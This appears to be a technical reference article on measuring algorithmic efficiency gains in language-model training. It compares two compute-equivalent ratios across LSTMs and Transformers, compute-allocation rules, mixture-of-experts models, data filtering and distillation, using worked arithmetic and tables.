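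The two fitted ranges also have no loss in common. Between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, the LSTM's loss falls from about 5.26 to 4.78, while the modern Transformer is already at 4.70 when its fitted range begins. Calculating a compute gap from the fits therefore requires extending at least one curve beyond its data. At a loss of 5.3, this mainly means extending the Transformer's curve down to about 10^15 FLOP. The researchers had runs there, and the individual training curves give a gap of 5.9 instead of the 7.9 from the fits. At a loss of 4.4, it means extending the LSTM's curve up to about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, where they had no LSTM runs.

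R requires a longer extrapolation than S. To calculate S at 10^22 FLOP, we need the loss of an LSTM trained with that much compute, which is five orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run used. To calculate R, we need the loss of an LSTM trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over eight orders of magnitude more than that run used.

Small errors in the slope therefore affect R more than S. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.072 and its loss at 10^17 FLOP stayed as fitted, S at 10^22 FLOP would fall from about 340 to 180, and R would fall from about 3,200 to 830. If the exponent were 0.093, the curves would be parallel and both ratios would be about 14 at every scale.

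These figures also assume that both power laws continue unchanged. R would be higher than the table shows if LSTMs improved more slowly outside the tested range than inside it, and lower if they improved faster. No LSTM run in the experiment is large enough to test this assumption.

### Tuning, depth and irreducible loss

The comparison also depends on how well the researchers trained the LSTM. Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the scaling relationship. As a precedent, they note that researchers long thought the optimiser stochastic gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until a later study found that most of the difference disappeared with the right settings.

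Poor tuning could distort the ratios in two ways. If it raised the LSTM's reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, the exponent would be right but the gap between the curves would be too wide. Lowering the LSTM's reducible loss by 10 percent throughout would cut S at 10^18 FLOP from 26 to about 8 and R from 91 to about 19, though R = S^1.39 would still hold. An error of this size is plausible, because removing dropout alone lowered the reducible loss by 13 percent in the one model tested. If instead the LSTM's settings became worse as the models grew, its curve would look too shallow, and the difference between the exponents would be partly an artefact of tuning.

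Gundlach and colleagues reply that they tuned all three designs equally and that their results agree with earlier work. Another group, using the same tokeniser and slightly different data, found Transformer exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues also consider their LSTM's performance consistent with the 2017 study from which they took its settings. The earlier work supports their Transformer slope much better than their LSTM slope, although they do cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also had the steeper curve.

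During training, corrections to the LSTM ran back through only 32 tokens at a time, although each passage had 128. This limits what the LSTM can learn about connections between distant words, so a longer span might have helped it. The short passages may also have held back the Transformer, whose direct access to earlier text should help more in longer passages. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

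The comparison may also be unfair because the Transformers gained layers as they grew wider, while the LSTM kept one layer at every size. Gundlach and colleagues report that single-layer LSTMs did noticeably better than two-layer ones at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tested. Earlier work had recommended one layer for an LSTM of about 10 million parameters, and had found that the best number of layers rises only slowly with size. These results support using one layer for the models in the experiment, but they are weak evidence about an LSTM with billions of parameters, which would probably need more layers.

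The irreducible loss also affects the exponents, because Gundlach and colleagues subtract it before fitting. Estimates from other studies range from 1.68 to 2.01, depending partly on the text. To check the value they used, the researchers fitted it separately for each design, allowing any figure between 1.3 and 2.2, and got close to 1.9 for all three. We would expect a shared value if the irreducible loss depends on the text and not on the model.

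Their runs ended at losses of roughly 3.7 or higher, so they give only an imprecise estimate of the irreducible loss. An error shared by both designs has a limited effect. A rough refit through two points on each published curve, using the Chinchilla team's value of 1.69, gives an S of about 300 and an R of about 2,400 at 10^22 FLOP, instead of 340 and 3,200. Both exponents become smaller, but their ratio hardly changes. An error that differed between the designs would have a larger effect, because it would change the shape of one curve relative to the other.

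### Data, post-training and the choice of LSTM

Ho also criticises the paper for neglecting data and post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text. Both designs learned from the same web text in the experiment, so the architectures can be compared cleanly, but the LSTM curve doesn't show what developers would have achieved with the datasets of 2017. Better data could also change the slopes, as Ho notes and Gundlach and colleagues accept.

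Post-training matters because R and S here are based only on the loss at predicting text. A developer may care more about whether a model can solve mathematical problems or write software. Nobody has shown that an LSTM and a Transformer with the same loss would benefit equally from post-training on such tasks, so R could differ for those abilities.

The experiment's modern Transformer is also some way behind current models. Another commenter on Byrnes's post listed many newer techniques the paper did not test, including several from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One of the paper's authors replied that they considered such techniques important, but that the paper covers only innovations from 2012 to the first half of 2023.

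The results apply to a particular kind of LSTM, and the researchers deliberately excluded variants from after 2018. Beck et al., in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, tested one of these, xLSTM, which has a redesigned memory and gates. In models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, it reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. Beck led the development of xLSTM, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Still, the result makes it unlikely that all networks with a running memory must scale worse than Transformers.

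Hernandez and Brown's version of the comparison gives the old methods more compute, data and tuning but no new ideas, so excluding xLSTM is consistent with it. The R of 3,200 at 10^22 FLOP applies to a developer who kept using the plain LSTM.

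## Improvements whose gain shrinks, reverses or exists in only one direction

In the fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers, the gap widens with every increase in compute, so R is larger than S, but not every improvement follows this pattern. When developers changed how they split compute between model size and text, the gain first shrank with scale and then grew. Filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce and can hurt when it is plentiful. With some other improvements, one method can't match the other with any amount of compute, so one of the two ratios has no finite value.

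### From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule

In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues work out what developers gained by replacing the budget split of Kaplan and colleagues with that of Hoffmann and colleagues. They write the Kaplan rule as

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

so the model grows much faster than its training text. For the Chinchilla rule they take the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its fitted constants, and choose the N and D that minimise the loss. N then grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55.

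They treat this loss formula as true whichever rule the developer follows, so they can calculate the gain without training anything. For a budget C, the Kaplan rule gives N and D, and the formula turns these into a loss. They then find the smaller budget with which the Chinchilla rule reaches the same loss, and divide C by it:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) × C × (28,737.9 / C^0.2482 + 20.337 / C^0.0756)^6.512

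The two fractions in the bracket are the parameter and data terms of the Kaplan-style model's reducible loss.

Like f(C), M(C) takes the old method's compute as its input, so it gives S directly, while R has to be solved for. The paper reports only M(C). The table is this reference's arithmetic from the formula, for two models with equal budgets:

| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule | S | R |
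|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million parameters, 960 million tokens | 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 5.5 × 10^18 | 170 million parameters, 5.3 billion tokens | 170 million parameters, 5.3 billion tokens | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The last row uses the compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues assign to 2023. With that budget, a Kaplan-style model reaches a loss of about 2.22, which a Chinchilla-style model can reach with only 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A Chinchilla-style model with the full budget reaches a loss of about 2.12, and a Kaplan-style model would need 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP to match it.

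The gap narrows and then widens because the Kaplan rule makes models too small at low budgets and too large at high ones. At 10^16 FLOP, its model is about six times too small and is trained on about six times too much text. As the budget grows, its model size approaches the optimum, and near 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP both rules give the same split between model size and text. Above that budget, the Kaplan-style model is too large for the text it gets, and the error grows without limit. The gain can't fall below one at any budget, because the calculation assumes that the Chinchilla rule is optimal.

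R uses the value of M at a larger budget than S does. At 10^16 FLOP, M is still falling, so R is the smaller ratio. At 1.3 × 10^22 it is rising, so R is the larger one, and the two keep separating. At 10^24 FLOP, S would be about 18 and R about 160. (The paper also gives a simple power law for M at very large budgets, but this drops the first fraction in the bracket too early. At 10^23 FLOP it gives 3.0, while the full formula gives 7.3.)

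A gap of this shape can also make the ratios agree by coincidence. An old model with 10^16 FLOP and a new one with about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP would give 2.6 for both S and R, although the curves are far from parallel.

All these values are derived, and some are better supported than others. The loss formula implies 64 tokens per parameter at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, well above the rule of thumb of 20, but using 20 would only lower S from 3.7 to about 3.4. The reversal at 10^16 FLOP is much weaker evidence about real models, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 70 million parameters or more, and both models in that row are far smaller. Gundlach and colleagues add that for many historical models, nobody knows which rule the developers followed, if either.

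### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token uses all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters can then grow a lot with little change in the compute per token. The parameters that a token uses are called active parameters.

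Gundlach and colleagues ran no mixture-of-experts (MoE) experiments. They took a gain of at most twofold from the literature and treated it as constant. Forethought disputes this, citing gains of 7-fold in one paper and 20-fold in another. In both papers, the gain grows with compute.

The factor of 20 comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They trained over 100 models, varying the size of the individual experts, the number of parameters and the number of tokens. According to their fitted laws, an MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and the factor passes 40 at budgets above 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are values of R, because the comparison starts from the new model's compute.

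Their largest MoE models had 3.7 billion parameters, of which each token used well under 100 million, and they trained on at most 130 billion tokens, which took less than 10^20 FLOP. The factor of 20 is therefore for a compute budget just beyond those of the MoE runs, and the factor of 40 is for one five orders of magnitude beyond them.

The 7 comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* by Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained over 300 models. They fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and used it to predict a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3 percent of its experts. This gain is also R, because their definition starts from the MoE model's loss. They then tested the prediction on one pair of models, an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, and the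 MoE model finished with a slightly lower loss. With equal tokens, the ratio of compute is roughly the ratio of active parameters, just over 7. This is a direct measurement at a useful scale, although one pair can't show whether the gain grows.

The choice between R and S matters little here compared with the disagreement between estimates of 2, 7 and 20. If R doubles from 20 to 40 as compute grows by five orders of magnitude, it rises by about 15 percent for each tenfold increase. Extending that trend to slightly lower compute gives an S of about 17 for a dense model with 10^20 FLOP, against an R of 20.

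Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, had found the opposite trend. They trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer, using three routing methods. Routing helped at every size they tried, but adding experts lowered the loss by less as the underlying model grew. If the gain in compute shrinks as well, R is smaller than S. Krajewski and colleagues report that if Clark and colleagues' law is extrapolated to larger models, dense models outperform MoE models above about a trillion parameters, where R would fall below one.

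The two groups made different assumptions about data. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for their larger models. In the fits of Krajewski and colleagues, the part of the loss due to limited text falls faster for MoE models than for dense ones, while the part due to limited parameters falls more slowly. If the text is fixed, only the parameter part changes as models grow, which favours dense models. If text and parameters increase together, the MoE advantage widens. Developers of large models do increase the text, so the widening gap is the better guide to practice. Whether R exceeds S thus depends on whether the amount of training text grows with the model.

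*The qs Inequality* (2026) also finds a shrinking gain, using published losses from DeepSpeed-MoE. At 350 million active parameters, a dense model would have to be 5.3 times larger to match the MoE model, and at 1.3 billion only 3.7 times. The paper calculates these factors from the measured losses by assuming that total loss follows a power law in model size with exponent 0.076. The decline nearly disappears if we first subtract an irreducible loss. With the Chinchilla team's value of 1.69, the dense model's reducible loss is 1.52 times the MoE model's at the smaller size and 1.51 times at the larger, which suggests a roughly constant gain. Clark and colleagues also fitted total loss, so part of the shrinkage they found may have the same cause.

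Saving FLOP may also not save time. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a hypothetical case where an MoE model needs half the FLOP of a dense one but reaches its target only 1.08 times faster with inefficient software, and 1.67 times faster with better software. The paper also reports that an older version of its training software slowed down as the total number of parameters grew. R and S count operations, so neither includes this slowdown, and a gain that grows when measured in FLOP could grow less when measured in time on real machines.

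### Filtering the training text

Developers usually discard most of the web pages they collect and train on the rest. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. They drew random samples from Common Crawl, a very large public scrape of the web. They then trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on each sample, with and without filtering, and allowed many passes over the same text. The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, kept about 2 percent of the text.

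On the smallest sample, of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. If training on everything is the old method and filtering is the new one, the gap starts above one and then falls below it. R is therefore below S, and it is less than one for a sufficiently good filtered model. A model with 1 billion parameters reached a loss of 3.37 on the unfiltered text. None of the five filtered versions matched that loss at any budget tested, so S has no positive value for that model.

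Filtered text runs out sooner, so a well-funded developer has to repeat it more often. Mohri and colleagues also suggest that a large model can handle bad text separately from good text, while a small one lacks the spare capacity. They prove that a very simple linear model behaves this way. To test this on language models, they added documents with shuffled words to the sample. The extra text made a 15-million-parameter model worse. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled text, except when there was eight times as much of it as original text. The researchers expected that longer training would bring an improvement even then.

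These reversals were measured on small samples, and they come later when more text is available. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat one of the standard filters after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes over the 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that with all 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl, the reversal would come near 10^30 FLOP. They compare this with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest current pre-training runs and a forecast of 10^29 FLOP by 2030. The extrapolation is to 24,000 times as much text as the 10-billion-token sample, and they tested only dense models without post-training.

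Filtering should therefore still save compute at present budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that claimed a tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline and found most older web datasets within a factor of three of one another between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. These figures are reasonable for models of that size, but they would overstate R for a much larger model if the gain shrinks as the small samples suggest.

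### Old methods with a ceiling

In the same experiment, we can also treat dropping the filter as the new method and filtered training as the old one. Filtered training levels off before it reaches a loss of 3.37, so no increase in compute would let it match the best unfiltered model, and R is infinite. S remains finite because unfiltered training can still reach any loss that filtered training reached.

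The formal definitions exclude such cases. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain may be undefined where an algorithm's performance levels off, since, informally, it would need infinite compute to match the better algorithm. The definition that Tian and colleagues use for MoE models applies only if a dense model can reach the same loss with some compute budget.

A shortage of text can produce a ceiling even when the architecture has none. In the Chinchilla loss formula, more parameters reduce only the first of the two reducible terms. If the amount of text is fixed, the second term stays where it is. Suppose the old methods can supply only 9 billion tokens, about the size of GPT-2's training text, while the new methods can supply as much as a developer wants. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, and with no repetition of text, the old methods can't get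 below a loss of about 2.36. The gap grows as the loss approaches that limit:

| Loss | Compute with 9 billion tokens | Compute with unlimited text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 8.3 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^20 | 4 |
| 2.40 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 5.0 × 10^20 | 70 |
| 2.37 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^20 | 3,300 |
| 2.36 | none is enough | 7 × 10^20 | infinite |

The data shortage makes no difference to an old model trained with less than about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, because the best split uses fewer than 9 billion tokens. S is then exactly one, but R is infinite for a model as good as Chinchilla, which has a loss of about 1.94 by the same formula. An analyst who measured only S for such a small old model would conclude that nothing had improved.

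Training on the same text several times lowers the limit but does not remove it. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes. Even if four passes were as good as having four times as much text, the limit in this example would fall only to about 2.14.

Real developers may face the same problem at a larger scale. The DCLM-Baseline filter leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens when applied to the whole of Common Crawl. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 190 billion parameters using about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP if repeated tokens are worth as much as new ones for four passes. The largest runs already use more. A developer with no other text would be approaching a ceiling, and a new source of data would have an R far larger than its S.

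This argument comes from a fitted formula, and the ceiling in the filtering experiment was measured on small samples. The idea that older architectures level off in the same way is a conjecture. The LSTM is a plausible candidate because its memory has a fixed size, but its fitted power law has no ceiling and the runs were too small to reveal one. Experiments may never settle such a case, because a curve that has stopped falling looks the same as one that falls very slowly over the range that experiments can cover. It is usually safest to state a lower bound, such as that R exceeds 1,000.

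### Methods that need a minimum scale

A method may also fail on models below a certain size. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might make small models worse but improve large ones, and point out that researchers who test ideas only on small models would miss them. Adding shuffled documents is a measured example of this pattern, though not a practical method.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is a more important candidate. A language model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Forethought notes that this requires some successes to begin with. A model that makes 64 attempts at each problem will almost certainly produce a correct one if it succeeds one time in ten. If it succeeds one time in 100,000, it will do so on fewer than one problem in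 a thousand, and nearly all the compute is wasted.

Forethought adds that small models reportedly level off far below larger ones under this kind of training, but considers the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. The existence of a minimum scale is still a conjecture because nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain across scales. Measuring it is difficult because this training follows several other stages, each with its own choices, and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those it trains on, for which there is no agreed test.

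A threshold, if there is one, affects the two ratios very differently. Suppose the method adds 20 percent to training compute, does nothing for models below 10^22 FLOP and gives a tenfold gain above that. A developer who uses the method then needs 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to match an old model trained with 10^20, so S is about 0.83. For a new model trained with 10^23 FLOP, R is 10. If the method stopped models below 10^22 FLOP from working at all, S would be at most 0.01. It would be undefined if we required an exact match, because every working model would be better than the old one.

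S falls below one only if developers must use the new method. If "the new algorithms" means everything developers know at the later date, they can leave out a step that doesn't help, and S is then one. This reading is more sensible for asking how little compute somebody would need to reach an old level of performance. The stricter reading, which requires the new method, suits an experiment on a single technique, and R is the same under both readings.

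Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and Berg (2025), who estimate that switching to them from conventional models is equivalent to using ten times as much pre-training compute, though they cost much more to run. This estimate has the form of R, and it gives no reason to expect that reinforcement learning would let a developer rebuild a much weaker model with a tenth of the original compute.

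### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation is the opposite case, because it saves a lot of compute at old levels of performance and little or none at new ones. A developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger model, the teacher. In a related technique, a strong model writes text, called synthetic data, for another model to learn from. Both techniques give the model being trained more useful examples than ordinary web pages do.

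In his Epoch AI essay, Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled version of the language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the compute. S is therefore about 33, or somewhat less if DistilBERT had to match BERT exactly. Ho adds that synthetic data can increase such savings.

The gap is large at every level up to the best available teacher and drops to about one above it, because there is no better model to copy. An old model normally lies below that level and a new frontier model above it, so S is large and R is close to one. The limit rises whenever someone trains a better model by other means. The DistilBERT saving was measured, but the claim about the frontier is inferred from how copying works. That inference is less secure for synthetic data, because a developer who keeps only the answers that pass a check can train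 on better text than the teacher usually writes. R could then exceed one.

The size of S also depends on whether the teacher's compute counts. BERT's own training is 100 percent of the original cost, so teacher and student together take 103 percent, and S drops from 33 to 0.97. By that accounting, distillation saves nothing the first time. If k students share one teacher and each carries an equal part of its cost, then

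S = 1 / (0.03 + 1/k)

This gives about 8 for ten students and 25 for a hundred.

The definition of S doesn't specify whether to include the compute used to train the teacher. Counting only the final training run, as Hernandez and Brown did, excludes it. That is appropriate for estimating how soon a second developer can catch up, because the teacher already exists and someone else trained it. It would be misleading for a developer starting from nothing, or if the owners of strong models stopped others from using their outputs.

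Even a follower with free access to a teacher should count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. At two operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter teacher needs 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, about a quarter of the compute used to train Chinchilla. If the developer discards some of the text, ending up with a trillion tokens takes more compute. The student's training run doesn't include any of this compute, so a value of S based on that run alone overstates the saving.

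## How the difference grows with the years between the algorithms

The difference between R and S usually grows with the time between the old and new algorithms. Over a longer period, developers adopt more methods that change the slope of the scaling curve. The later model also normally has far more training compute than the earlier one, so R is measured at a much larger scale than S. Even without new discoveries, R keeps rising after a single change of slope for as long as training budgets grow.

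### More changes of slope

For two power laws at equal compute, R = S^(b/a), where a is the old exponent and b the new one. A later invention that steepens the curve again raises b but doesn't change a. For LSTMs and Transformers, b/a is about 1.39. If another invention raised the exponent by the same proportion, from 0.093 to 0.129, b/a would be about 1.93, and a hundredfold saving would correspond to an R of about 7,100 instead of 600. Improvements that only shift the curve in parallel raise R and S but don't change b/a.

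Scale-dependent changes have been rare, so they increase the difference in steps. Gundlach and colleagues identify two between 2012 and 2023, the switches from LSTMs to Transformers and from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule. Mixture-of-experts models may be a third, if their gain grows with compute.

Small experiments may miss some of the progress from model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han suggest that research on model design mainly made larger training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, too little for such problems to matter much, so the suggestion remains untested.

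Some new methods, such as filtering the training text, seem to narrow the gap at high performance instead. So more years between the algorithms leave time for more changes of slope, but those changes may not all go the same way.

### One change of slope and ten years of larger budgets

To isolate the second cause, suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers and afterwards change nothing except the size of their training runs. The old model is an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP. The first Transformer has the same budget, and later ones get 4.1 times as much each year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models. The values below are this reference's arithmetic from their rounded fits:

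| Years after the switch | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | S | R | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 26 | 91 | 9.1 × 10^19 |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10^19 | 26 | 470 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 26 | 2,400 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 26 | 22,000 | 2.9 × 10^28 |

S stays at 26 because neither the old model nor the method of matching it changes. R rises because each year's Transformer reaches a lower loss, and an LSTM needs a larger increase in compute to match it. The Transformer's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, but the LSTM's would have to grow 7.1-fold, so R grows by a factor of 7.1 / 4.1, or about 1.73, every year.

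Over ten years, R rises about 240-fold even without another new algorithm. The size of the increase depends on how fast training compute grows. If compute only doubled each year, R would reach about 1,300 after ten years, and if it stayed at 10^18 FLOP, R would stay at 91. The increase depends just as much on the difference between the slopes of the two algorithms' curves. The curves for the historical and modern Transformers are nearly parallel, so the compute growth behind the 240-fold rise would raise their R only from 1.33 to about 2.5.

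The table illustrates the difference by extrapolation. For the last row, we assume that we know the loss of an LSTM trained with 2.9 × 10^28 FLOP, which is over eleven orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the experiment used.

Byrnes describes a similar case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He imagines that Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10 × N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then scale up without changing the algorithms. An analyst who attributes the whole change to the passage of time would still record an extra tenfold algorithmic improvement between 2018 and 2025, or about 39 percent a year (Byrnes gives 50 percent).

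Byrnes finds this way of counting very confusing. R did rise tenfold, because developers who had kept using LSTMs would have fallen further behind. But the rise isn't evidence of a steady supply of inventions that would continue even if training budgets stopped growing.

### The reconstruction for 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain historical progress. They estimate that the improvements of 2012 to 2023 give a total gain of 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute budget they assign to 2023, but only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. The algorithms are the same in both cases, so the roughly 170-fold difference comes from scale.

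The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of about 1,270, and everything else contributes about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88 percent of the total. The 2.6 is roughly the 1.33 measured for four refinements to the Transformer multiplied by the twofold gain assumed for mixture-of-experts models. Within the 1,270, the Chinchilla rule contributes a factor of 3.7 at this budget, which leaves a factor of about 340 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers that still follow the Kaplan rule.

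A developer who trained only small models would have gained much less from the same research. Gundlach and colleagues compare algorithmic progress with hardware, where doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain in a decade. A 20-fold gain from algorithms is smaller than that. They conclude that new algorithms benefit developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

The total gain is very sensitive to the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25 percent smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its fitted value, so only the slope beyond that point changed. When they held the constant A fixed instead, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This second range is less informative, because changing the exponent alone also changes the predicted losses at scales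 where they had measurements. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

The 25 percent is a scenario, not a confidence interval. The statistical uncertainty in the LSTM exponent is at most 0.001, or about 4 percent of the difference between the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the data. The first version of their paper had a total of 6,930 for the same years, about twice the current figure, which gives some idea of how much the result can change.

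Other writers still use numbers from the first version. Forethought quotes a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with growing compute budgets, and a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, which it converts into doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. The 13-month doubling time is also an unreliable guide to progress at constant compute because, as Forethought points out, nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers. Without that switch, efficiency would have doubled far more slowly.

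The yearly rate also depends on how many years an analyst spreads a one-off change over. A 21,400-fold gain over eight years is about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives 2.23-fold a year for a total gain of over 20,000-fold, which implies a period of about twelve years. The totals are nearly the same, so the rates differ mainly because the periods start in different years.

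Larger budgets probably don't explain all measured progress. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a more likely explanation. This is a reason not to extend the reconstruction's account to recent models, though it doesn't contradict the reconstruction itself, which covers prediction loss up to 2023.

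### The choice of reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the growth rate of efficiency depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. They take a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with the leading compute budget of its year. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0 percent when measured against dense Transformers.

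The growth rate is zero because they assume that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as dense ones, and a constant factor doesn't grow. If the gain instead doubled over five orders of magnitude of compute, as Krajewski and colleagues' fitted laws suggest, the rate would be about 9 percent a year, still far below 63 percent.

If the reference is instead a third option, Transformers that follow the Kaplan rule, the formula for the Chinchilla gain implies that efficiency falls until budgets reach about 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP and then rises. An analyst could therefore report growth, decline or no change for the same models.

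Even with LSTMs as the reference, the growth rate depends on how it is calculated. The rounded fits give 73 percent a year for R, and 48 percent for S if we calculate S for a new, hypothetical LSTM with each year's leading budget. For the one LSTM with 10^18 FLOP in the table, S doesn't grow at all. The published rate of 63 percent lies between the first two. Small errors in the exponents could explain why it differs from the 73 percent for R, since an LSTM exponent of 0.069 instead of 0.067 would lower that rate to 63 percent.

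Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a growth rate is meaningful only for a fixed reference algorithm, and that an old baseline may overstate progress relative to current methods. For R and S, the amount of compute must also be fixed. For example, "63 percent a year relative to LSTMs" is incomplete until we know whether the LSTM is one historical model or is trained with a larger budget each year.

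### Multiplying yearly gains

Analysts often estimate a yearly factor and compound it over a longer period. Compounding is exact if every factor is measured at the same level of performance. Suppose that at some fixed level, 2016 methods need four times as much compute as 2020 methods, and 2020 methods need three times as much as 2024 methods. Then 2016 methods need twelve times as much as 2024 methods, because the compute needed by the 2020 methods cancels out.

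In practice, analysts tend to measure each period's gain on models from that period. The level of performance then rises from one factor to the next, and the middle terms no longer cancel. In the following invented example, the numbers are the units of compute that each year's methods need to reach three levels of performance:

| Methods | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
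| 2016 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 2020 | 50 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 2024 | 25 | 200 | 10,000 |

The best model of 2016 reaches the low level with 100 units of compute, the best model of 2020 reaches the middle level with 1,000, and the best model of 2024 reaches the high level with 10,000. From 2016 to 2024, S is 100 / 25 = 4 and R is 10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000.

S is 2 for the first four-year period (100 / 50) and 5 for the second (1,000 / 200), which gives a product of 10. R is 10 for the first period (10,000 / 1,000) and 20 for the second (200,000 / 10,000), which gives a product of 200. Neither product equals S or R for the whole period.

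The chained S is too high because its second factor comes from the middle level, where the 2024 methods save more compute than at the low level. The chained R is too low because its first factor comes from the middle level, where the gap between the 2016 and 2020 methods is smaller than at the high level. Whenever every gap widens with performance, both products fall between the true S and the true R. If the curves were parallel, all four values would be equal.

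An analyst who measures S every few years and compounds the results would therefore get 10. This figure overstates how much compute developers in 2024 would save when rebuilding the 2016 model, and greatly understates how much compute developers would have needed to match the 2024 model with 2016 methods.

The 3,360-fold total may be an example from real data. Gundlach and colleagues combine the gains of successive changes to get it. If we instead compare the endpoints directly, using the rounded fits at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and their twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, S is about 730 and R is about 7,200. The published total lies between them, but its exact position means little because rounding errors are large this far from the data.

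### Improvements that overlap

Multiplying the gains from several improvements can also give the wrong total if researchers measured each gain separately. For example, two changes might fix the same weakness, so the second adds little once a developer has made the first.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped in older versions of its components one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. An older way of representing the order of tokens raised the requirement by 44 percent. Moving the step that keeps internal numbers in range back to its earlier position raised it by 87 percent. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5 percent.

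Multiplying the separate gains from the changes made since 2017 gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55. When the researchers restored all four older components at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

The second result adds no independent evidence of overlap, because its prediction of 21.7 is the gain from the LSTM to the historical Transformer multiplied by the same 3.55. Both predictions are therefore too high by the same factor, about 2.7. The size of the error also depends on how the researchers read the curves. The fits give a gain of 1.33, but individual training curves give a gain of 2.7, which would make the prediction of 3.55 only about 30 percent too high.

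This is probably because developers adapt components to one another. An old component can work worse in a modern model than in its original design, so replacing the new component with the old one can overstate the new one's contribution.

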